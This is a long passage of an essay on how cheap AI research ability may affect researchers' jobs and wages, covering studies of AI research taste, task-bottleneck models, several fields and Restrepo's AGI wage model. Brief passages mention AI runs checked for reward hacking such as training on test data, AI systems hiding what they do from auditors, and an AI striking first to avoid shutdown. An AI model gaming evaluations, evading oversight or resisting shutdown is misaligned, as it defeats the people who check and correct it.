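*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the most careful comparison of human and AI ideas, though it is now rather old. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated AI-written research proposals above those of experts, and this paper tested whether the AI ideas would still score higher after researchers carried them out. Each of 43 researchers in natural language processing chose a topic and was randomly assigned one idea from it. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

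On a scale of 1 to 10, the overall score of the AI's ideas fell from 5.38 as proposals to 3.41 as finished projects, while the score of the experts' ideas fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The AI's decline was larger by a statistically significant margin, as were its declines in novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The experts' final lead is not statistically significant if each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI's advantage disappeared, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

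Part of the decline came from replacing human ratings with automatic ones. Several AI proposals called for native speakers or specialists to rate the outputs, which impressed reviewers but was too slow and expensive to do. However, the result stays the same without the six ideas affected by this change. The larger problem was that reviewers tended to assume a proposed method would work.

Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so testing an idea cost about $2,700 in pay. A funder who relied on the reviews of the proposals would have spent this money on the AI's ideas. The study covered only new ways of prompting language models and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current systems, so its scores are weak evidence of what AI can propose today.

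*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used models from the autumn of 2026. Six of them read seven new papers on language processing, working alone or as a team. For each paper they proposed five small experiments, ranked them and predicted their outcomes. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty checkers judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

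The models were much worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, picking the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well as using its ranking. This may not matter much at current prices, because an agent's five experiments cost about $15 to propose and run, so a laboratory can run all five and ignore the ranking. The poor ranking would be a serious weakness if each experiment cost $2,700. Kanke had no human researchers to compare the models with, and AI made all the judgements of quality.

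Models seem to be worse at proposing novel approaches than promising topics. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals by six models with what research communities in four areas of computer science worked on. The models were better at finding the directions a community took than the concrete approaches it pursued. The comparison measures agreement with a community, which can be wrong about what is worth doing.

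### Experiments on choosing and judging

AI does best at choosing experiments when someone else has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight AI research problems to 24 human experts and 20 models. Participants could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent did all the programming, which separated the choice of experiments from coding skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much chip time a participant needed to reach a given score, so needing half the time counted as twice the taste.

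The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including the chip and the coding agent in both cases. The expert's attempt therefore cost about 32 times as much, even before allowing for the model's better results. The best models' taste score has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

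These problems suit machines because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model's result fell by half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

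Some forecasters think AI will stall without truly new ideas, but in this kind of research a lack of invention does not distinguish AI from the people it would replace. An AI labeller checked 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a component missing from the literature, and it found none among the experts' solutions either. Most of the better work from both groups combined known methods.

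Anthropic has tried a similar comparison on real work. It had models suggest the next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't mean that the model has better judgement in general. The comparison is more useful for tracking progress. A model from five months earlier had scored 51%.

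Judging other people's ideas is a different skill, and the results on it conflict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that frontier models of the time did no better than guessing at which of two research ideas would work better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

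By contrast, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a fairly small model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. It was right about 83% of the time, and this held for papers published after the training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored almost as well without the special training. Taste would already be cheap if citations measured it well, but citations partly reflect fashion, and the paired papers had clearly different citation counts. More importantly, the model saw the abstracts of finished papers, whereas a funder has to decide before anyone knows the result.

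Together, the experiments suggest that AI can already replace people at choosing experiments within a well-defined problem. There is still no good test of how well AI chooses the problem itself. The best evidence that people are still better at this is the gap in *TASTE*, which rests on only 92 pairs from one field.

The experiments give little support to the idea that taste will be well paid, even if people keep it. The experienced researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Discussion and a focus on confident judgements raised this to 68%, and the 77% applies only to pairs with a large difference in scores. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' scores for proposals were mostly weak predictors of the finished projects' scores. If experts can't agree on which proposals are good, a funder will struggle to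 identify the people whose choices deserve a high fee. It may simply pay those with a good record, some of whom were lucky.

There may also be little paid work in setting research directions. Anthropic estimates that it makes up a single-digit percentage of the work in its own field. If the figure is 5%, and people do only that part at their present wages, the same projects would need a twentieth of the current payroll. Researchers as a group would need twenty times as many projects, or much higher pay for setting directions, to earn what they earn now.

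### Goals and the right to be paid

A machine can take a researcher's place if it can do the work, even if it has no goals and no legal claim to wages. People may assume it needs all three because human employees have all three. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 physics problems for $116 without anyone first establishing whether it had goals.

Whether AI systems have goals doesn't settle who receives the money they earn. A racehorse has desires, but its owner gets the prize money. A charitable foundation can own a patent and collect the royalties even though it has no desires in the ordinary sense. The law currently treats AI systems as property, so their owners receive what they earn.

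Goals could still affect the cost, because somebody has to watch a system that pursues something other than what the buyer wants. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run for solutions that broke the rules to get a high score, such as by training on test data. It found none among the final submissions of the four newest leading models, but a buyer would still have to pay for the audit. If the systems could hide what they were doing, checking could become expensive enough to make people the cheaper choice again.

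*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes an economy in which machines do earn wages. It is run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. A skilled em can be copied as often as employers like, so the copies compete until their wages fall close to the cost of the hardware they run on. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages, so they depend on income from what they own.

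The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher that can keep its own earnings. Suppose it does a task for $10, of which $2 pays for compute. Today its owner keeps the other $8. If the system owned itself, it could keep the $8 unless someone offered an identical copy for less. With free copying, the price would drop towards $2, and nearly all the money would go to the owners of compute. A limit on the number of copies would protect the system's income, but the human who used to do the task wouldn't get the $8 under any of these arrangements.

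Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose such rights for a different reason, to reduce the risk of conflict between humans and AI. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), they argue that the law should let AI systems with goals of their own make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Without these rights, they say, humans have reason to shut a powerful system down before it acts against them, and the system has reason to act first. If the two can trade, each has something to lose from a conflict.

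For research budgets, the main change would be that a system could refuse work that paid too little. This would protect human researchers only where the relative cost is already close to 1. Even if Astra charged ten times its present price for a physics calculation, an answer with an hour of human checking would cost less than $130, compared with $800 for a specialist's day. Systems with money might also hire people for tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, such as laboratory work. But they might equally spend it all on compute, and neither Hanson's model nor the case for AI rights gives researchers a reason to count on being hired.

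### Mathematics as a human activity

Some mathematicians reject the comparison between human and machine results altogether. The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh gives the strongest statement of this view in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. He adopts Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". The idea of a right angle is one such object. A person may forget it, but people who learn it end up with the same idea. On this definition, mathematics takes place in human minds and in what people communicate to each other, and a proof on paper or in a computer is only a means to that.

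The questions come from people too. Venkatesh quotes the mathematician Edward Huntington, who observed in 1937 that the axioms determine the answer to a question once we ask it, but don't require us to ask it. Huntington attributed the questions, the definitions and the choice of axioms to "human volition".

Venkatesh's examples show how much of mathematics is adapted to human minds. Mathematicians usually define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra, with several short axioms. A computer program proved that one complicated equation is enough. The proof takes about thirty lines, and it is hard to see how any line leads to the next. Venkatesh says he could never use that definition in his course. Number theorists like to work with remainders after division by a prime, because most of school algebra still works there. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved an olympiad problem using remainders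 after division by a number that usually isn't prime, where ordinary division can fail. A machine with different limits on memory and time has no particular need for the concepts that people find convenient.

If this is right, the example of the two suppliers doesn't apply to mathematics. A theorem that answers nobody's question and that nobody understands is a different product from one that changes how people think, even if the two look the same on paper. Giving the machine better taste wouldn't remove the objection, because the standard for good taste is what matters to people.

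This is a good reason to doubt that machines could take over the purpose of mathematics. It is a much weaker defence of mathematicians' salaries, and Venkatesh doesn't offer it as one. He calls mathematics "a servant of the broader culture" and warns that the system that trains mathematicians may not survive. People can also decide what research is for without employing many human researchers. A bank that wants to know whether its encryption is secure already has a purpose, and can buy a machine-generated proof. Mathematicians can expect funders to pay them for the human part only if those funders want people to understand the mathematics, not just to have the answer.

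## Why the effect differs between fields

A mathematician can settle a conjecture by reasoning alone. A chemist with an idea for a medicine has to make the compound and test it on cells and animals, and doctors then need years to find out whether it helps patients. If AI did the thinking in both fields for free, mathematicians would have little paid work left, but drug companies would have more compounds to test and might need more people to test them.

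### How tasks combine

Jones uses the adoption condition to decide who does each task, and then works out what happens to the whole project. Three numbers describe a field:

- γ is the share of its research tasks that machines can do.
- C is the machines' average cost advantage on those tasks. At C = 100, a dollar spent on machines gets as much done as $100 spent on people. The average leans towards the tasks where the machines' advantage is smallest.
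- θ is a negative number that measures how strict the bottlenecks are. The further it is below zero, the less a good result on one task can make up for a bad result on another.

If r is the output on each task, progress is a kind of average:

progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

At θ = −1 this is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) imagines a cancer laboratory whose output becomes infinite on half its tasks and stays at 1 on the rest. The ordinary average across tasks would be infinite, but the harmonic mean is 2.

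Jones takes the value of −1 from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study measured how the abilities of human team members combine, so the figure is only a reasonable guess for teams of people and machines. Statistical software provides rougher evidence. It takes seconds to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and such analysis is a large part of what economists do. Jones doubts that economic knowledge has grown anywhere near that much faster, but admits that its growth is hard to measure.

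### Why cheaper machines can raise the labour share

For a laboratory with a fixed budget, Jones derives the share that goes to people:

labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + (γ ÷ (1 − γ)) × C^(θ ÷ (1 − θ)))

At θ = −1 the exponent is −1/2, so the last factor is 1 ÷ √C. Suppose machines can do half the tasks in a laboratory that spends $10 million a year. If machines cost the same as people for the same output (C = 1), the labour share is 50%, so people get $5 million. If machines are 100 times cheaper (C = 100), the labour share is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, so people get about $9.1 million.

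The laboratory now spends only $0.9 million on the machines, which do 18 times as much work as before. It spends the rest on the human tasks, because those limit the project's speed, and gets 1.8 times as much human work done. The harmonic mean of 18 and 1.8 is about 3.3, so research goes 3.3 times as fast.

If machines can instead do 99% of the tasks with the same cost advantage, research goes 84 times as fast as it would with people alone, but people get only 9% of the budget.

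| Tasks machines can do | Labour share at C = 1 | Labour share at C = 100 | Speed at C = 100, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 28 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 84 times |

Researchers lose part of the budget when machines take over more tasks, and regain some of it when machines get cheaper at the tasks they already do. The second effect depends on the square root of the machines' cost advantage, C, so C has to grow a great deal to make up for broader automation. If machines go from doing half the tasks to doing 90% of them, C has to rise 81-fold for people to keep the same share of the budget. People can recover at most the share they had before machines arrived, which was the whole budget.

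In Mark Daley's thought experiment, spending shifts steadily from people to AI because Daley assumed an elasticity of substitution above 1. In Jones's model with θ = −1, the elasticity between tasks is 1/2, so spending moves towards the tasks that did not get cheaper. Within a single task in that model, however, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper one gets all the work. A real budget will look more like Daley's if AI is mainly taking over new tasks, and more like Jones's if AI is mainly getting cheaper at tasks it already does.

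The model treats wages and the budget as fixed. Because wages are fixed, the extra $4.1 million pays for more researchers and raises nobody's salary. The fixed budget matters even more, because a funder that wants only as much progress as before can cut the $10 million to about $3 million. People would get 91% of that, or $2.75 million, instead of $5 million. The labour share would rise, but nearly half the researchers would lose their jobs. Bottlenecks therefore protect researchers' income only if funders spend most of the savings on more research.

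### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists don't need a laboratory, and GPT-6 Astra can already do many of their calculations about 340 times more cheaply than an expert, counting only the cost of tokens. If these calculations are half of a theorist's work, people would get 95% of a fixed budget under the formula with C = 340. If AI could also choose the problems, check the answers and write the papers, leaving people 1% of the tasks, they would get 16%. Theorists' income as a group therefore depends much more on how much of the rest of the job AI can do than on how cheap calculations become.

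AI tools also search the literature for contradictions between existing models, and proof assistants check the logic of derivations. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) leave it to people to decide whether an anomaly matters and to invent hypotheses where there are no data to learn from. In March 2026, they expected AI to take over new tasks slowly in theoretical physics, so that ordinary physicists would be safe from displacement for longer than biologists. By October, that forecast already looked too cautious for calculations.

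Theories also have to be tested, and producing them more cheaply doesn't make particle accelerators any cheaper. At the Large Hadron Collider, AI filters trillions of particle collisions. But the economist Bronwyn Hall, in a discussion of Jones's paper, points out that people still do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics, although computers have transformed several of them. New instruments can also create new work for people.

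When the bottleneck is equipment, the money goes to whoever builds and runs it. Jones considers a field that spends a third of its budget on things other than labour. If AI became infinitely good at half of those non-labour tasks, and telescopes, accelerators and buildings accounted for the other half, research would go only 44% faster at θ = −1.

### Software and computer science

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. In software, testing is usually digital, like the earlier stages, so AI can repeat the whole process thousands of times without making anything physical. In chip design, AI has cut the time for laying out a chip's circuits from months to hours, but a factory still has to make the chip, and engineers have to test whether it is reliable.

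The share of tasks that AI can do is also rising quickly. According to METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every four months in 2026. People still decide what to build and for whom. In computer science, they also weigh how much computing a system needs against how well anyone can understand it, and check that a good score reflects a real advance rather than a quirk of the test data.

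Software is also one of the few fields where researchers have tried to count the tasks. PaperBench, a test from 2025, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that graders can mark separately. The best AI at the time managed 21% of the work, and Jones suggests using this share to estimate γ. The figure is now badly out of date, but the method is sound, and other fields could copy it. However, a simple count gives a five-minute step the same weight as one that takes a week.

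If machines can do most of the tasks in software, employment there should be affected early, and there are signs that it has been. Oettl cites a 2026 study by Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve, who found about 500,000 fewer coders in the United States than expected from trends before large language models. The number of coders was still growing, but much more slowly. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, could explain part of the gap, and most coders don't do research.

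### Economics

Economists need hardly any equipment either, but their work is harder to automate than proving theorems. As Jones describes it, an economist writing a paper typically starts with a question, then looks for data and a method that might answer it. Often the data turn out to be unsuitable and the search begins again. The robustness checks come next, and then the writing.

AI can help with nearly all of this. Huiyu Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed who interviewed Jones, now has AI check whether a paper is consistent with its code, which Li couldn't do before. Language models can also stand in for survey respondents, so economists can try out a questionnaire or a theory before paying for real answers. Li and Jones both said that they are now often the bottleneck in this work.

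People still have to decide what the data can prove. Economists often rely on natural experiments, such as a law that applies in some towns and not in others. AI can estimate the law's effect in minutes, but somebody has to judge whether the towns were comparable. As Agrawal and colleagues observe, no algorithm has removed the need for this judgement, which may matter more when the algorithm is hard to understand.

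Other obstacles are administrative. An economist who wants to use confidential US government data has to propose the project, get approval from the Census Bureau, work through a secure data centre and have the results cleared before publication. Cheaper analysis doesn't shorten any of these steps. But a delay protects wages only if it creates paid work. Economists can start another project while they wait for approval, so the delay slows economics down without creating much work for them. Jones's model has no such delays, because every task in it takes paid labour or capital.

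What protects economists is thus mainly their judgement, and AI could take that over without any help from robots.

### Drug discovery and clinical trials

Drug discovery has an unusually expensive bottleneck. Oettl puts clinical trials at more than ten years and about $2 billion per drug. (Estimates of this size usually include money spent on drugs that failed.) AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures for the three phases from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States:

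| Phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

The phases add up to between two and seven years, so Oettl's ten years probably include preparation and the gaps between phases. On these figures, six or seven drugs in a hundred get through all three phases. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success*, reports that regulators approve about 12% of candidates, which is a higher success rate, and that this rate has changed little in decades. The industry spends about $140 billion a year testing drugs in people.

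AI has made the first steps of drug discovery much cheaper. It can predict a protein's shape and then pick out, from billions of molecules, those likely to bind to it. But *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a leading journal of the field, points out that a search for binding molecules considers only some of the properties a medicine needs. The review calls AI's effect on clinical results so far "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski (2026) explain in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that drugs from AI get stuck in Phase 2 trials like any others, because that is where a drug first has to be shown to work in patients.

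By October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as discovered by AI is disputed, because the company that found it used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about current AI, because even a very good molecule that an AI system designed in 2024 could easily still be in trials.

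Better AI could even lengthen the queue for Phase 2 trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI, worries that an abundance of drug candidates will make the industry's research less productive. In Jones's terms, C is rising on the early tasks while γ stays well below 1.

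If drug companies keep their budgets, Jones's model implies that money saved on finding molecules goes into more trials. Most of that money would go to doctors, nurses and the contract companies that run trials, and very little to the chemists whose work became cheap. The labour share of drug research could therefore rise even as chemists lost their jobs. Trial staff seem fairly safe for now. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would probably take over statistics and regulatory documents, but not the work of setting up trials at hundreds of hospitals and recruiting patients there.

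AI could save a lot of money by predicting which drugs will fail, even without making any trial shorter. In an older analysis for the OECD, Szalay estimated that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. This looks plausible because, on the FDA's figures, the same improvement would raise the share of drugs that get through all three phases from about 6% to about 15%. Szalay also cites an estimate that AI guidance at every step might save slightly over $1 billion per new drug.

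Some of the delay comes from rules, which governments can change. In September 2026, the FDA began taking applications for a pilot that speeds up permission to start testing a drug in people (FDA, 2026). The pilot pairs drug makers with research institutions (Wu, 2026). This should help companies reach Phase 1 sooner, but it doesn't shorten Phases 2 and 3.

### Laboratory and field biology

In one well-known case, making a research step very cheap led to more work for people. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can predict a protein's shape in seconds, when determining it in the laboratory might have taken years. A 2024 study by Cavalli, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories then hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions. Jones's model predicts this result for a field where machines do only a few of the tasks. But these laboratories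 may have drawn staff and money from others, so the study doesn't show that biologists as a whole gained.

AlphaFold also does only one thing, whereas newer systems can do much of a biologist's desk work. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, a 2026 essay on neuroscience, describes AI agents that draw new conclusions from published brain recordings in minutes. One public archive holds more than 1,000 such datasets. Researchers have made limited use of them because each takes a lot of effort to learn and combining dozens was impractical. If AI can answer a question from old recordings, nobody has to pay for a new experiment, so cheap analysis could reduce demand for laboratory work as well as increase it.

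People still have to carry out experiments on animals. According to the essay, this will likely last until robots become better than people at physical experiments, which is probably many years away. People also have to refine vague questions. Even a simple term such as "activity" has several definitions in neuroscience, and the answer can depend on which one the researcher uses. In field biology, somebody has to reach the site, and a breeding season may come only once a year.

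### Robots and simulated experiments

This explanation assumes that people will keep doing the physical steps of research and that those steps will stay slow. If robots could run the experiments, or simulations could replace them, the effect in biology and drug discovery might become more like the effect in software.

Simulation is making some progress. A simulated drug trial can take a month or less. In July 2026, the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and predicted no significant benefit. Novartis had expected the drug's sales to peak at $5 billion a year. The real trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value. Beasley reports that BioinvestGPT got five out of six such predictions right. That is promising, but coin tosses would get at least five right about one time in nine.

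A simulation depends on data from earlier experiments or on a theory that describes the system well, and in biology both are often lacking. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, expects AI to transform the industry eventually, but he told Primack and Rychlewski that AI first needs more data on cells and populations. Simulation is difficult even in chemistry. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to look for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics then questioned whether the selected materials would bind the gas properly, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had never set out to identify materials conclusively.

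For now, simulations are more useful for deciding which experiments to skip than for replacing them all. Even this could reduce the work available to people. If drug companies skip half the trials that would have failed, they need fewer trial staff, unless they spend the savings on testing more drugs.

Robots are a greater threat to researchers' income, because they would take over the tasks that the model assigns to people. They already make and measure new compounds in some chemistry laboratories, although a chemist still has to tell a real result from an instrument fault. If robots raised the share of tasks that machines can do in a field from 90% to 99%, the labour share at C = 100 would fall from 53% to 9%. Biology would still be slow, because research would have to wait for mice to age and for patients to recover or relapse. But biologists could lose their protection anyway, because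 nobody is paid for that waiting.

An essay in The Transmitter compares biologists to the hand-loom weavers of the Industrial Revolution. After machines took over spinning in the 1760s, cheap yarn made weavers prosperous and drew new people into the trade for several decades, until factories installed power looms. The essay predicts a similar boom for biologists, which could last 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

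## What would set researchers' wages

In Jones's model, a laboratory hires people at the going wage and can't change it, because R&D is a small part of the economy. That is reasonable if AI transforms research and little else. A statistician whom a drug company no longer needs can work for a bank, so the drug company has to pay the statisticians it keeps roughly what banks pay. But if AI can also do the bank's statistics, and most other intellectual labour, the statistician has no better job to go to. The value of an hour of human work then depends on what machines can do and what they cost.

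### Comparative advantage and the price of compute

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI one day becomes better than them at every task, because AI needs compute, which will always be limited, and human brains don't. Suppose an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor. If the compute for the AI appointment could instead do engineering work worth $2,000, it should be used for engineering, and the human doctor should see the patient.

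The same can happen in research. Suppose an hour of compute yields either 100 proofs or 50 reports, and an hour of a person's work yields 1 proof or 2 reports. The machine is far better at both. But in the time it takes to write a report, the machine could have written two proofs, while the person could have written only half a proof, so the person has a comparative advantage in reports. If the person writes a proof and the machine writes two reports, the laboratory gets one proof and two reports. If they swap tasks, the laboratory gets four proofs and two reports from the same amount of work and compute.

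The person's two reports save 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 hours of compute. If compute rents for $10 an hour, the saving is worth $0.40, and no laboratory will pay more than that for an hour of the person's time. If compute rents for $2,500 an hour, the most a laboratory will pay is $100. The person does the same work in both cases, so comparative advantage guarantees a use for people but not a good wage.

A forum post, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, makes the same objection. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, although they all have a comparative advantage in something. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet there are 40% fewer of them in the world than in 1890, and 90% fewer in Europe. Smith also discusses horses, and says that good wages are possible but not guaranteed in a world of superior AI.

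If other employers paid more, a researcher offered $0.40 an hour would leave, and the laboratory would use machines for its reports as well. A low wage ceiling in research alone would therefore mainly push researchers out of research jobs. It would determine their income only if AI were as cheap in all other work.

For some research tasks, the ceiling on wages is already low. A correct physics calculation from GPT-6 Astra cost $104, including an hour of human checking. A specialist needs about a day to do the same calculation, so a laboratory should pay at most $104 for that day, even if the specialist's answer needed no checking. Physicists earn more than this because they also do work that AI can't yet do as cheaply.

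People often object to Smith that compute will become so cheap that comparative advantage stops mattering. Smith replies, partly correctly, that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so the value of whatever else the compute could do. Suppose a new model produces ten times as many proofs and reports per hour of compute. If each is still worth as much as before, an hour of compute rents for $100 instead of $10. The person saves a tenth as much compute, so the ceiling on their wage stays at $0.40. If the model improves only at reports, the ceiling falls to $0.04, because compute still rents for $10. If it improves only at proofs, the ceiling rises to $4, because compute rents for $100 and the person saves as much of it as before.

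Wages thus depend on how hard a person's work is for machines compared with other work. A report writer's wages fall when AI gets better at writing reports, but not necessarily when AI improves in general. The calculation also assumes that output keeps its value as more of it is produced. That is doubtful within a single field, since a funder that badly wants ten proofs may have little use for a thousand.

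People may not even get all the work they are relatively good at. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that it can be cheapest overall to give a step to AI even if a person could do that step for less. Suppose AI does the steps before and after it. Using a person for the middle step means stopping, checking the AI's work and handing the result back. If AI is good enough at the neighbouring steps, letting it do the middle one too is cheaper, however large the person's advantage at that step.

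### Restrepo's model of the whole economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a whole economy in which compute sets the value of human work. Restrepo assumes that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of valuable work. For each kind of work, some finite amount of compute can then match an hour of a person's effort. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

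The AGI premise covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and even care work. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. It may need an enormous amount of compute to make up for not being human. The premise holds for therapy if some amount of compute is enough, even if using AI for the job isn't worth the cost.

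Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. If its quantity stayed fixed while output grew without limit, its value would grow without limit too. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely valuable. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work as examples, and adds that the work of academic economists may belong here too.

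In the long run, AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Suppose AI made all the bread and people made all the wine. The economy would have ever more bread and the same amount of wine, and at some point a little compute would be worth more making wine than making bread. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained two centuries ago with two countries that trade cloth and wine. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices.

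Once AI does some of all the work, an hour of human labour is worth exactly the compute it saves. People do best at the tasks that would take AI the most compute. Restrepo calls the compute needed to match a skill s at its most demanding task its compute-equivalent units, or CEU(s). If A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, the wage is

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

In the example of the proofs and reports, CEU(s) is 0.04 hours of compute and A is $10 an hour, so their product is $0.40. This was a ceiling on the wage, but it becomes the actual wage when AI writes some of the reports.

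If all work is bottleneck work, the economy behaves as if it had a single pool of compute. The pool contains the real compute, Q, and the compute-equivalent of everybody's labour. Restrepo assumes constant returns, which means that twice as much of every input produces twice as much output. Total output is therefore A times the size of the pool, and workers' share is their part of the pool:

labour share = human compute-equivalents ÷ (Q + human compute-equivalents)

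Suppose everybody's work together is worth 100 units of compute, and each unit adds $1 billion to output.

| Real compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| 900 units | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $10,000 billion | $100 billion | 1% |

Total wages stay the same in every row. The labour share tends to zero because compute grows and the human part of the pool doesn't. Nearly all the income ends up with the owners of compute.

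The model doesn't predict how soon this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21, which would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Even if computing capacity doubled every year, it would take roughly 16 to 23 years to match all eight billion people. But the estimate of the world's computing power dates from 2023, and a machine doesn't need as much computation as a brain to do the same work. It clearly needs very little for the physics calculations.

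Supplementary work doesn't lead to rising wages. People may keep doing it, but only because so many of them can do it that their wages are below the cost of using AI. If their wages rose above that cost, employers would switch to AI. Restrepo calls it an intriguing possibility that much of today's work may escape automation. Fortune (2026) reported this more strongly, as an argument that most human work isn't important enough for anyone to automate.

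Restrepo argues in his slides for *We Won't Be Missed* that AI-generated entertainment would still compete with work that people value because a human does it. Even if everybody thought some form of art infinitely valuable, it would pay rising wages only to a select few. Some mathematicians describe their own subject as work of this kind, and it could perhaps support a small number of famous mathematicians in the same way.

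### When compute does the science

Restrepo also extends the model to science. Science improves technology, and better technology makes all compute and labour more productive. A number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In models of this type without AI, long-run technological progress depends on growth in the population, because only people can do research. With AGI it depends on growth in compute:

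growth of technology = growth of compute ÷ β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, technology improves by 5% a year and output grows by 15%. Growth can therefore continue even if the number of scientists shrinks, but it becomes infinitely fast only if the growth of compute does.

The extension implies that wages would rise as technology improves, a hopeful result that Restrepo doesn't draw out. Better technology lets each unit of compute produce more, which raises the value of labour that saves compute. In the example, wages in production would grow by 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years. The labour share would still tend to zero, because output grows by 15% a year.

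Restrepo gives no formula for scientists' wages, but the same reasoning should apply to them. If compute rents for the same price in science as elsewhere, scientists earn the value of the compute their work saves. They could then become richer even though they were no longer needed for research, but only if the amount of compute needed to match them eventually stops falling, as the model assumes. If AI keeps getting more efficient at research in particular, scientists' wages could fall while everybody else's rise.

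Restrepo also works out how much compute should go to science. If an economy's technology lags behind what its research resources could achieve, science should get an especially large share at first. In the long run the share falls to a level that depends on β and on how much people care about the future. If β is 2, that level is always below a third.

### Why total wages need not fall

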